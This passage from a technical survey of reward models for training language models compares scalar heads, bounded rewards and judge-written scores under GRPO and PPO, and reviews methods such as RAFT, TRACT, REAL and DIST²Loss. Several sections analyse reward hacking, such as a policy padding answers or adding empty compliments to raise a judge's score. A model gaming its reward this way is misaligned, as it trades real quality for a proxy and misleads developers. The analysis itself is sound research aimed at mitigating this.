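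Light tails do not rule out over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues observed it in their scalar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on the quality of the answer. In one example they give, the error is light-tailed and averages zero but affects only answers of middling quality, so nearly all answers with extremely high proxy scores are middling ones that the model overrated.

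### What a bound protects against

A written score from 0 to 9 rules out the construction in the proof. An answer that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.09 to the average. More generally, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gain in average reward to

range of the scale × √(KL / 2).

At a KL divergence of 0.002 nats, a policy scored from 0 to 9 can gain at most about 0.3 points, compared with 15 under the power law.

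Developers can give a scalar head the same protection. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies the logistic function to the difference, giving a reward of σ(r − r_ref). In the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. For stability, the method averages the result over several references. An answer that ties with its reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, after which any further increase in score adds less than 0.02.

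Not every reward from tokens is bounded, because the log of a token's probability can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. The protection therefore comes from the bound, not from the use of text.

A bound has to apply to each answer's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues consider applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward instead. With heavy-tailed errors, a few extreme answers can still bring that average close to its maximum, so the optimal policy has a KL divergence near zero and unchanged quality. They also warn that a bound can misrepresent what matters. For example, a trading program that earns the same reward for a large profit as for an enormous one has no incentive to make the larger profit.

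How much the bound matters also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a sigmoid has no effect on it. In GRPO, no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. If seven answers score about 7 and one scores 100, the outlier gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get with a score of 8 if the other seven were exactly equal. But the outlier also inflates the standard deviation to about 31, so a difference of 0.2 between the scores of two ordinary answers becomes a difference of less than 0.01 in their advantages.

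These calculations predict that an unbounded scalar reward is most dangerous in PPO without reward clipping or rescaling, that a sigmoid removes most of the extra danger, and that the score's range matters much less in GRPO. A policy can still exploit a bounded reward by writing more and more answers that wrongly receive a 9, because the bound limits only the gain from each answer.

### What rounding does to a group of answers

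Suppose a scalar reward model scores four answers 7.1, 6.9, 7.8 and 7.2. A judge that writes whole numbers might give them 7, 7, 8 and 7. A slightly stricter one might write 7 for all four. GRPO turns the three sets of scores into these advantages:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1, 6.9, 7.8, 7.2 | 0.34 | −0.45, −1.04, +1.64, −0.15 |
| 7, 7, 8, 7 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
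| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the best answer still gets the largest advantage, but the optimiser can no longer distinguish between the other three. In the third row, the reward has no effect on training, even though the developer has had four answers generated and judged. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such tied groups, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

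Judges often give two answers the same score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that GPT-4o's most probable digit on a nine-point scale was the same for both answers in 17% of test pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's in 35%, even though each pair contained a clearly preferred answer. The expected score picked the better answer in about 70% of the tied pairs, so taking only the most probable digit had discarded useful information. A policy's answers to one prompt are probably more alike than the answers in these pairs, so they would likely tie more often. A scale with 99 possible scores lowered the tie rate to 24% for Llama but raised it to 20% for GPT-4o, perhaps because judges tend to output the same few numbers.

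Rounding also hides small errors in a reward model, but it hides small improvements too. Suppose an empty compliment at the start of an answer adds 0.2 points to the model's unrounded score. A scalar score rises by 0.2 every time, while a written score changes only when the 0.2 carries the answer across the boundary between two digits. If the boundaries fall at unrelated places from prompt to prompt, the written score rises by a full point one time in five, so the average reward for the compliment is still 0.2. The same is true of a real improvement worth 0.2 points. Coarse scores should therefore make learning slower and noisier for good and bad habits alike. If most answers fall well inside one digit, the optimiser gets little or no signal from either the compliment or the improvement.

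### How the standard deviation enlarges errors

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so 7, 7, 8 and 7 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 9 and 1. If the four answers are equally good and the judge mistakenly gives one of them an 8, this one-point error pushes the policy as hard as a true difference of eight points. Dr. GRPO, another variant, omits the division, so the mistaken 8 has an advantage of 0.75, while a 9 among 1s has an advantage of 6.

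Scalar scores have the same problem at a smaller scale. Scores of 7.00, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.00 also give the third answer an advantage of 1.73, even if the extra hundredth is noise. Errors too small to change the digit don't affect a written score, but scalar scores almost never tie exactly, so GRPO enlarges even meaningless differences between them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe each reward as a true value plus noise, so the variance within a group is roughly the sum of the two variances. When the true values are close together, most of the variance is noise, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that noise as large as real differences in quality would be. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using a scalar Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing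 the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark they ran with GPT-4o as the judge, from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics, where a program awarded 0 or 1 without noise, the division made little difference. They trained one model per setting, so part of the gain may be chance.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards therefore quadruples this limit if all else is equal.

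Averaging several judgements gives finer scores, but the division can then enlarge smaller errors. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows this for recommendation lists, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If 40 people responded, one list in the group that matches an item only one person named can get the same advantage as a list that matches an item all 40 named. One training run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the fortyfold enlargement as a worst case.

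### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied what happens when a reward model barely separates the answers that a policy is likely to write. They measured separation by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because the same reward model may separate one policy's answers well and give another's nearly identical scores.

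They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy. A policy learns from differences in reward between its own answers, so when these differences are tiny, the gradient is almost zero.

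A reward model can rank every possible answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the probable answers and its scores differ widely only for answers that the policy almost never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but gives a high reward to one good answer. Their proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The comparison also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every complete answer.

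Their experiments with real language models treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five scalar proxies on different mixtures of data and built a seventh reward function by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking. After bringing all seven to a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B on each with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

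Across the five proxies and the compressed reward, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset had a correlation of −0.51, though the negative sign partly reflects the deliberate inclusion of the compressed reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The advantage of high variance did not last. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because high variance speeds up all learning, including learning the proxy's mistakes.

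None of the seven rewards came from written scores, but the argument also applies to them. A judge may rank answers well across the whole scale and still give a 7 to everything the current policy produces, which makes the reward variance for that policy zero. On other prompts, rounding increases the variance, as when 7.1, 6.9, 7.8 and 7.2 become 7, 7, 8 and 7. Written scores should therefore concentrate learning on prompts where the answers fall on both sides of a rounding boundary. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small differences, so a nearly flat reward causes noisy updates rather than small ones, unless the scores tie exactly.

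### One sample, many samples or the expected score

The answer "A sponge" had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the digits 7, 8 and 9, which gives an expected score of 8.1. A second answer had probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same digits, which gives 8.3. The table shows how often each way of reading the score ranks the second answer above "A sponge".

| Readout | Second answer ahead | Tie | Second answer behind |
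|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable digit | never | always | never |
| One sampled digit | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Average of 64 sampled digits | about 95% | rarely | about 5% |
| Expected score | always | never | never |

Sampled digits average out to the expected score over many draws, but a single draw is very noisy. If four answers all have the probabilities given for "A sponge", sampling produces four equal digits only 7% of the time. In the other 93% of groups, GRPO favours some answers over others that are equally good. These random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but they slow training and can hide small real differences between answers.

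*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's inconsistency in the same way, as a random error added to each answer's true reward. If the errors are normal and have the same standard deviation as the true rewards, an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation above the mean of a large group gets an advantage with the correct sign 84% of the time. If the errors' standard deviation is twice as large, this falls to 69%.

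Averaging reduces the noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many calls. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, averaged 64 calls per solution for two of its judges. That is manageable for an evaluation but takes a lot of compute if repeated for every answer in a training run. A single pass can give the expected score, which is the limit of this average, if the judge gives its score immediately and the developer can read its token probabilities.

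Neither method corrects a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer. If an empty compliment moves even a little probability from 7 to 9, the expected score rises, and the policy can learn from the increase. Expected scores should therefore behave more like scalar scores than like written ones, with faster learning, fewer ties and earlier exploitation of small biases.

### Why reasoning turns the expected score back into a whole number

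When a judge reasons first, its text often contains a conclusion such as "a strong answer with one minor flaw" before it reaches the score, and the score token mostly repeats it. The judge's uncertainty has not disappeared. It has moved from the last token to the choice of reasoning:

p(score) = sum over all possible reasonings of p(reasoning) · p(score after that reasoning).

Suppose half of a judge's possible chains of reasoning mention a flaw and lead to a 7, while the other half omit it and lead to an 8. The expected score across all of them is 7.5. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.98 to the digit its reasoning supports and 0.02 to the other, the expected score from a single run is either 7.02 or 7.98. To approximate 7.5, a developer has to average the scores from several runs, which again takes the extra compute of repeated calls.

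*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the spread of scores when models did and did not write a brief explanation before scoring. On a nine-point scale, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3, and that of Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.8 to 0.5. The small remaining spread was still informative, as expected scores were more accurate than the most probable digit, at 87.4% against 85.1% for GPT-4o and 72.7% against 69.6% for Llama. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama's expected score to 79.3%. The models had no special training as judges and were asked only for a brief explanation, so the loss in accuracy may not apply to judges trained to reason at length.

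Verdict probabilities have the same weakness. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of the preferred answer's letter often collapses after explicit reasoning, and builds rewards from rankings instead.

GRPO can magnify tiny differences between expected scores because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a judge wrote 8 for each of four answers, GRPO would make no update. But if their expected scores were 7.98, 7.99, 7.98 and 7.98, the second answer would get an advantage of 1.73 from a difference of a hundredth of a point. Whether this helps depends on how much of that difference is signal. A developer who wants fine-grained scores from a reasoning judge can reduce the risk of amplifying noise by leaving out the division or by setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

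### When most answers get the top score

As a policy improves during training, or learns to produce what the judge rates highly, its scores approach the top of a bounded scale, leaving little room to score later solutions higher. Some judges score near the top from the start. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores close to 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the range.

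If each answer independently has a 95% chance of receiving the maximum score, about two-thirds of groups of eight are complete ties. Most of the rest contain seven maximum scores and one lower one. The lower answer then gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38 each. At this stage, the policy learns mainly to avoid whatever the judge occasionally marks down. If the judge marked down a good answer by mistake, the update pushes the policy strongly away from it.

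Saturation should slow over-optimisation, because a policy gets no extra reward for making a top-scoring answer more extreme. Under a scalar reward that keeps rising with length, by contrast, the policy can keep raising its score by writing longer answers. But saturation can also keep a policy stuck on a trick that reliably scores 9, because better answers also score 9 and the reward does not favour them. A saturated judge is therefore likely to make both the proxy and gold scores plateau, and the gold score may plateau at a low level.

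A sigmoid on a scalar head flattens gradually and seldom produces exact ties. Answers that score 4 and 5 points above the reference earn rewards of 0.982 and 0.993. The difference of 0.011 is almost negligible in PPO, but GRPO restores it to full size by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The policy can then keep raising the score in the region that the sigmoid was supposed to flatten.

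### Avoiding written numbers altogether

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward for robots from a model's token probabilities. The reward estimates from video how far a robot has progressed with an instruction such as putting a pen in a cup. In an earlier method, GVL, a vision-language model receives the video frames in shuffled order and writes a progress number for each. GVL worked well with Gemini but poorly with open models. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at expressing progress in numbers.

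Their method shows the model the video up to time t with the statement that it depicts a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is

r = log p("True").

They chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated progress and the order of the frames, averaged over 33 collections of robot videos.

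| Model | Written progress numbers (GVL) | Log probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The open models evidently contained much more information about progress than appeared in their written numbers. The output format is only one possible reason for the difference, because GVL also shuffles the frames and has the model give all the numbers at once. Gemini did worse with the new method, possibly because its interface requires a chat format, which also made the open models do worse.

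A score that only rose with time would have a perfect correlation here, so Chen and colleagues also paired successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward, a log probability, fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in typical probability from about 0.19 to 0.006. The log probability clearly separates the two cases, which might well have received the same written verdict.

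The logarithm makes the reward separate failures well but saturate near success. Raising the probability of "True" from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds only 0.01. The reward has a ceiling of zero and no floor, so a single badly misjudged answer can incur a huge penalty but cannot earn a huge reward. The score for detecting success included log p("True") − log p("False"). This difference is unbounded in both directions and is the kind of scalar head that a language model's output layer already contains.

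They also used the reward to decide how strongly a robot policy should imitate each step of human demonstrations. Weighted training did better than ordinary imitation on all six tasks, with ten trials per task. The policy copied recorded actions, with a cap on each step's weight, so it could not search for behaviour that made "True" more probable without completing the task.

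## Static tests of methods that restore numeric distance

If the correct score is 5, cross-entropy treats a judge that leans towards 1 exactly like one that leans towards 4. The simplest fix changes how a developer reads the score from the model's probabilities. Other fixes change the training loss, and some of the newer ones are designed for judges that reason before they score.

Tests of these methods use fixed sets of answers with reference scores. Many report squared error, which measures how close the judge's scores are to the reference scores, or the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. A judge that gives every answer two points too many can have a perfect correlation and a large squared error. Such a constant shift does not affect GRPO, so correlation would be the better measure for it, except that these correlations pool answers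 to many prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

A static test can establish that a repair brings scores closer to the labels or improves the ranking of answers, but not whether a policy would exploit the repaired judge less. The four studies with the most detailed results on judges ran only static tests and did not train a policy against the repaired judge.

### Reading the score differently

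Regression-aware inference, or RAIL, leaves the model unchanged and picks the number v with the smallest expected squared error:

sum of p(k) · (k − v)² over all scores k.

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = sum of k · p(k), the expected score. For the judge described earlier, which puts probability 0.4 on 9 and 0.3 each on 5 and 4, using the expected score instead of the most probable digit lowers the expected squared error from 12.3 to 5.0. For absolute error, the best number is instead the median, which is 5 here.

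RAIL can only use information already in the model's probabilities. *TRACT* tested it on two models that had not been trained as judges and that scored answers from 1 to 5 without reasoning first. Averaged over four test sets, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.25 for Mistral-7B and 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result almost matched the 0.57 from a copy of the model that was given ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and wrote its scores as digits.

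For judges that reason first, the gain is often small. *REAL* compared the two ways of reading the score on the same test sets.

| Judge | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 0.436 | 0.437 |
| Mistral-7B after 100 training steps | 0.512 | 0.521 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, a specialised judge | 0.591 | 0.607 |

This fits the earlier finding that reasoning concentrates the probability on one digit. Spearman's rank correlation also rose in all three cases, but Kendall's, another measure of rank agreement, fell. Kendall's probably fell because the labels contain many ties, which a continuous score almost never reproduces.

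### Training the expected score

Regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, uses the expected score during training as well. With s for the label and ŷ for the expected score, the loss is

(ŷ − s)².

The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of score k is

2 (ŷ − s) · p(k) · (k − ŷ).

Suppose the label is 5 and the judge gives 5 a probability of 0.6. If the other 0.4 is on 1, the slope of RAFT's loss with respect to the logit for "1" is 3.07. If it is on 4, the slope for "4" is 0.19. RAFT therefore pushes the distant score down 16 times as hard as the near one, whereas cross-entropy pushes both down equally hard.

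The RAFT loss depends only on the expected score, however. If the label is 5, a judge that gives probability 0.5 each to 1 and 9 has a loss of zero. The update can also favour a wrong number. If the judge gives probability 0.6 to 5, 0.3 to 1 and 0.1 to 9, its expected score is 4.2, which is too low. RAFT then raises the logits of "5" and "9" equally, because a small increase in either one lifts the expected score by the same amount. Cross-entropy would lower the logit of "9". Several later methods combine the two losses, which limits this problem.

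Other losses depend on more than the average. *REAL* describes number token loss as a regression loss applied to number tokens. One version uses the average distance from the label, the sum of p(k) · |k − s|. For the judge split between 1 and 9, that distance is 4, so the loss is no longer zero. Smooth MMD, from Zuo and colleagues, builds on maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to compare two distributions using a table of similarities between their possible values. If the table lists 4 and 5 as similar, moving probability from one to the other changes the loss only slightly. Zheng and colleagues object to losses based on distance and propose Digit Entropy Loss instead.

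*TRACT* tests RAFT on judges. The training data were about 100,000 answers with scoring rubrics and scores from 1 to 5, all generated by GPT-4. One of the four test sets resembles the training data, and the other three contain answers from 2023 chat models such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over the four test sets.

| Training and readout | Reasoning first | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
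|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, written score | No | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| RAFT, expected score | No | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| Cross-entropy, written score | Yes | 0.557 | 0.574 |
| TRACT, expected score | Yes | 0.650 | 0.675 |

For Mistral without reasoning, the correlation rose by 0.135. It rose much more on unfamiliar test data (from 0.279 to 0.483 on MT-Bench) than on data like the training set (from 0.890 to 0.932). The RAFT judge differs from the cross-entropy judge in both loss and readout. The comparison does not include a no-reasoning judge trained with cross-entropy and read by its expected score, so it does not isolate the effect of RAFT's loss.

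RAFT is easiest to apply when every possible score is one token. For a scale of 1 to 100, *REAL* suggests rescaling the labels to a range of 0 to 9 and converting the result back. A label of 7.3 then corresponds to a mixture of neighbouring digits, and the judge never has to write a two-token number.

### Spreading the target over nearby scores

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, change the target instead. Ordinary training gives the labelled score a target probability of 1 and every other score 0. Their method, DIST²Loss, adds a second target that falls off with distance:

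q(k) = exp(−(k − s)² / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all scores).

With τ = 1 and a label of 5, the target probabilities are 0.56 for 5, 0.21 each for 4 and 6, and 0.01 each for 3 and 7. Chung and colleagues describe this as a normal distribution with a variance of 1, but their formula gives a narrower distribution, with a variance of about 0.5.

The full loss is

cross-entropy + α · KL(q, p),

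where KL(q, p) is the divergence of the judge's probabilities from the spread-out target, and α is 0.1. For a single label of 5, the loss is smallest when the judge gives 0.96 to 5 and about 0.02 each to 4 and 6, so the second target changes the ideal answer only slightly. It also distinguishes mainly between close scores. If the label is 1, the target is practically zero for both 4 and 9, and a judge that leans towards 9 gets about the same correction as one that leans towards 4.

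Numbers that span several tokens need extra steps. Chung and colleagues give more weight to digits in higher places and add a close neighbour to the targets. If the target is 40, the neighbour might be 39, and the loss then treats 3 as a correct first digit. They note that judging each token separately still cannot show which digit caused an error.

To test reward models, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 21,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The judge gave an overall score from 0 to 20 and then five separate scores. They calculated the final reward as a probability-weighted average and measured accuracy on RewardBench, where a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. They compared DIST²Loss with plain cross-entropy and with a classifier built on the same base model.

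| RewardBench category | Classifier | Cross-entropy | DIST²Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 83.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| Difficult chat | 34.7% | 49.3% | 69.1% |
| Safety | 39.9% | 79.2% | 86.5% |
| Reasoning | 73.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Average | 58.0% | 75.3% | 85.3% |

The comparison with cross-entropy is more informative, because only the loss changes. A control experiment also supports numeric distance as the explanation. When Chung and colleagues assigned random distances to the scores, accuracy was 76.0%, hardly better than with cross-entropy alone. If the benefit came from spreading probability over arbitrary scores, it would have appeared with random distances too.

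A small test, in which the model predicted a fourth point on a line from three others, gave a less clear result. The average error was 0.113 with cross-entropy and 0.092 with DIST²Loss. Spreading part of the target evenly over all the digits, regardless of distance, reduced the error to 0.099, which is two-thirds of the improvement. However, these differences are close to the variation between runs.

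The size of the gain on RewardBench depends heavily on α.

| α | Gain over cross-entropy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.9 |

Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 removes three-quarters of the improvement. Chung and colleagues report that they fixed α at 0.1 without tuning it, but they also report that their results come from single or very few runs, so the peak may be partly due to chance. Every tested value of α did at least slightly better than cross-entropy alone, so the evidence for some gain is stronger than the evidence for a gain of ten percentage points.

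The classifier represents scalar reward models poorly. In pairs where the better answer was to refuse a dangerous request, it preferred the refusal only 0.4% of the time, while the judge trained with cross-entropy did so 93% of the time. The judge had probably kept more of its base model's safety training because its output layer was unchanged. Other classifiers in the comparison ranged from 46.1% to 81.9%, and the best of them was trained on 2 million examples. The result suggests that generated scores are a good choice when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about well-trained scalar models.

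Cross-entropy should also need the most help when data is scarce, because it recovers the distances between scores only if there are enough labels. Experiments with robot arms support this. In the easier of two test settings, DIST²Loss raised the success rate from 49.6% to 53.9% with about 1,000 training examples, but only from 88.5% to 89.5% with about 100,000. Chung and colleagues accept that the advantage would disappear with unlimited data.

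One of their examples shows a preference that a policy might exploit in such a judge. The question asks who created Superman. One answer names the two creators and adds details about the first comic book, and the judge's expected helpfulness score for it is 2.81 out of 4. Another gives the same names and the year in a single sentence, and its expected score is 0.96. RewardBench lists the longer answer as better, so the benchmark counts this as a success. A policy could still learn from this preference to pad every answer with background, and accuracy on existing pairs would not show at what point the judge stops rewarding the padding.

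### Repairing judges that reason first

Adding squared error to a reasoning judge raises a new difficulty, because the expected score depends on the reasoning that comes before it. *TRACT* combines the two losses for each training example:

λ · (ŷ − s)² + cross-entropy on the reasoning and the score.

Training takes two stages. In the first, the judge learns from reasoning written by GPT-4. The trained judge then writes its own reasoning for every training example, and the method replaces the judge's score with the original label. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the base model learns from these examples.

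In the first stage, the judge learns to read scores from GPT-4's reasoning, but in use it must rely on its own. The second stage addresses this gap. After the first stage, the judge's typical error on its training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 points with its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 points with either the training text or newly written reasoning. Starting the second stage from the first-stage model instead of a fresh copy lowered the average correlation on the test sets from 0.650 to 0.515.

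Further variants separate the loss from the readout. All three judges in this table are Mistral models trained on self-generated reasoning.

| Loss on the score | Readout | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Written score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Cross-entropy and squared error | Expected score | 0.650 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from reading the expected score, and the rest from adding squared error to the loss. Reading the expected score helped much more here than in the judges tested in *REAL*, and the training method may explain why. Some of the self-generated reasoning supports one score but is labelled with another, so the judge learns to treat its reasoning as an imperfect predictor of the label and spreads its probability over several digits. Sampling one digit then adds noise that the expected score avoids.

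Reasoning contributed relatively little. RAFT reached 0.623 for Mistral without reasoning, 0.027 below TRACT, and the difference for Llama was 0.033. Comparing TRACT with a plain written score would make the gain from reasoning look much larger unless the comparison also controlled for the loss and the readout.

The cross-entropy on the reasoning is also necessary. When the researchers trained first with cross-entropy and then with squared error alone, the judge began to produce broken or endless reasoning. It often left out the fixed phrase that marks the score's position, so the software could not locate the score.

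### Training a judge with reinforcement learning

TRACT treats all the reasoning in its training data as equally good. *REAL* instead lets the judge write several pieces of reasoning for each example and reinforces those that lead to better scores. The judge takes the place of the policy, and its reward is calculated from the reference labels:

r = −(ŷ − s)² + λ · log p(s).

The update has two parts. One makes reasoning that earned a high reward more probable. The other adjusts the score probabilities directly, as in ordinary training, because the correct score is known and the judge doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

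The training data and test sets were the same as for TRACT. For the first three rows of results below, training started from a finished TRACT model based on Mistral-7B, and only the reward changed.

| Further training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.632 |
| Reward of 1 for the exact score, otherwise 0 | 0.641 |
| Negative squared error of the written score | 0.634 |
| REAL | 0.679 |

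Squared error on the written score was thus no better than rewarding only exact matches. According to *REAL*, the starting model already reached the correct digit in many of its attempts, and all of those attempts received the same reward. Using the expected score in the reward distinguishes between them. If the label is 5, reasoning that leads to an expected score of 4.99 receives a higher reward than reasoning that leads to 4.70, even though the judge would write 5 in both cases.

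The paper attributes the improvement to the combination of this reward with the two-part update, but its experiments suggest that the reward matters more. The correlation was still 0.673 without the direct adjustment of the score probabilities. This supports the earlier argument that whole-number rewards provide little training signal when most of a group ties. It is not evidence about over-optimisation, because the reward comes from fixed labels that the judge cannot manipulate.

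*Beyond Token-level Supervision*, introduced in the discussion of split numbers, also applies reinforcement learning to the decoded number, so the reward can reflect the size of the error even when a score spans several tokens. That advantage disappears when every score is a single digit, which may be another reason why rewarding the written score did so little for the Mistral judge.

The gains from REAL carried over to larger models. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation was 0.527 before training, 0.626 after RAFT and 0.710 after REAL. However, the RAFT baseline in *REAL* was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4. Its Mistral results, which average 0.556, are identical to those of TRACT's first stage. RAFT without reasoning had reached 0.623 in *TRACT*, so REAL's advantage over the better version of RAFT is about 0.06 for Mistral, rather than the 0.12 gap in *REAL*'s table.

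All of Mistral's improvement over TRACT came from the three less familiar test sets. On the set that resembles the training data, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932. The gains on the less familiar sets are encouraging for use in training, since a policy also moves away from the answers the judge has seen. But the answers in those sets came from ordinary chat models that had not been optimised against the judge.

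Another test gives more reason for caution. It compared the Mistral judges with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on answers from recent reasoning models. REAL agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81 to 98 of 750 answers, depending on the model that wrote them, and TRACT on 56 to 85. REAL was consistently better, but agreement on at most 13% of answers is low, even if only exact matches were counted.

Averaging over ten pieces of reasoning instead of one raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681. This removes some of the concern about how much compute a reasoning judge needs to give fine-grained scores, at least for correlations over a whole dataset. But a policy's answers to one prompt may differ by only a few tenths of a point, so variation in the scores that hardly affects the correlation could still change how those answers are ranked.

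### Expected scores against a value head

Ji and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a scalar head and text scores with numeric distance restored. Their judge rates proposed steps in proofs written for Lean 4, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs. Experts scored each step from 1.0 to 5.0 for logic, fit with the current state of the proof, and clarity. The judge writes a critique followed by a whole-number score for each quality, and the reward for each quality is the expected score calculated from the probabilities of the five digits.

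Expected Value Alignment trains the judge with cross-entropy on the text plus half the squared error of the expected scores. The text contains rounded labels, while the squared error uses the original ones. If the experts gave a score of 3.6, the judge learns to write 4 while putting enough probability on lower digits to make the expected score 3.6.

All the trained models in the comparison started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The value head is a scalar head trained with squared error.

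| Model | Squared error, logic | Squared error, fit | Correlation | Correct step ranked above flawed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, written score | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Value head | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Expected Value Alignment | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

The value head's scores were closest to the labels, while Expected Value Alignment had the highest correlation and ranked pairs best. Both can be true because scores that are slightly too high or too compressed can follow the labels well and still have a larger squared error. Expected Value Alignment's scores would therefore suit best-of-n better, but PPO is sensitive to the scale of the reward as well as to ranking.

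The differences come from only about 1,800 training records and 400 test records. Even if the ranking test had 400 pairs, the 3.4-percentage-point lead over the value head would be only about 1.3 standard errors, treating the two results as independent. The value head also produces no critique, so the comparison changes both the format and the reasoning. Ji and colleagues could have separated these effects by adding a scalar head after the critique.

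The improvement over written scores also has several causes. Expected Value Alignment differs from that baseline in its loss, its readout and the greater precision of its training labels. If the decimal parts of the labels are evenly spread, rounding alone adds about 0.08 to the squared error, roughly half of the difference in the table. The study does not report expected scores for the judge trained with cross-entropy alone, which would have shown the effect of the readout.

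The ordinary written score did worse than the scalar head here, although it did better than the classifier in the study by Chung and colleagues. The judge in that study used a probability-weighted average, and the scalar model was a classifier. Here, the written baseline used the parsed whole number, and the scalar head learned from scores with decimals. These differences could easily reverse which format does better, so neither result supports a general ranking.

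Ji and colleagues argue that finer scores would help reinforcement learning, because coarse rewards can make advantage estimates noisier. They did not test this and left training with PPO to future work. In preliminary trials, sampling a different critique could change the score, so they had the judge always choose the most probable token. This makes the reward repeatable, but it also gives a policy a fixed target. If the critique of an answer misses a flaw, the judge will miss it every time the policy writes that answer.

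### A better regression head

The comparisons so far used simple heads. A typical scalar head reads only the hidden state of the last token, while some others average the states of all the tokens. Su and Lease (2026) argue in *RELISH* that both approaches can lose information, because the last state may omit a detail from early in the text and an average may dilute it.

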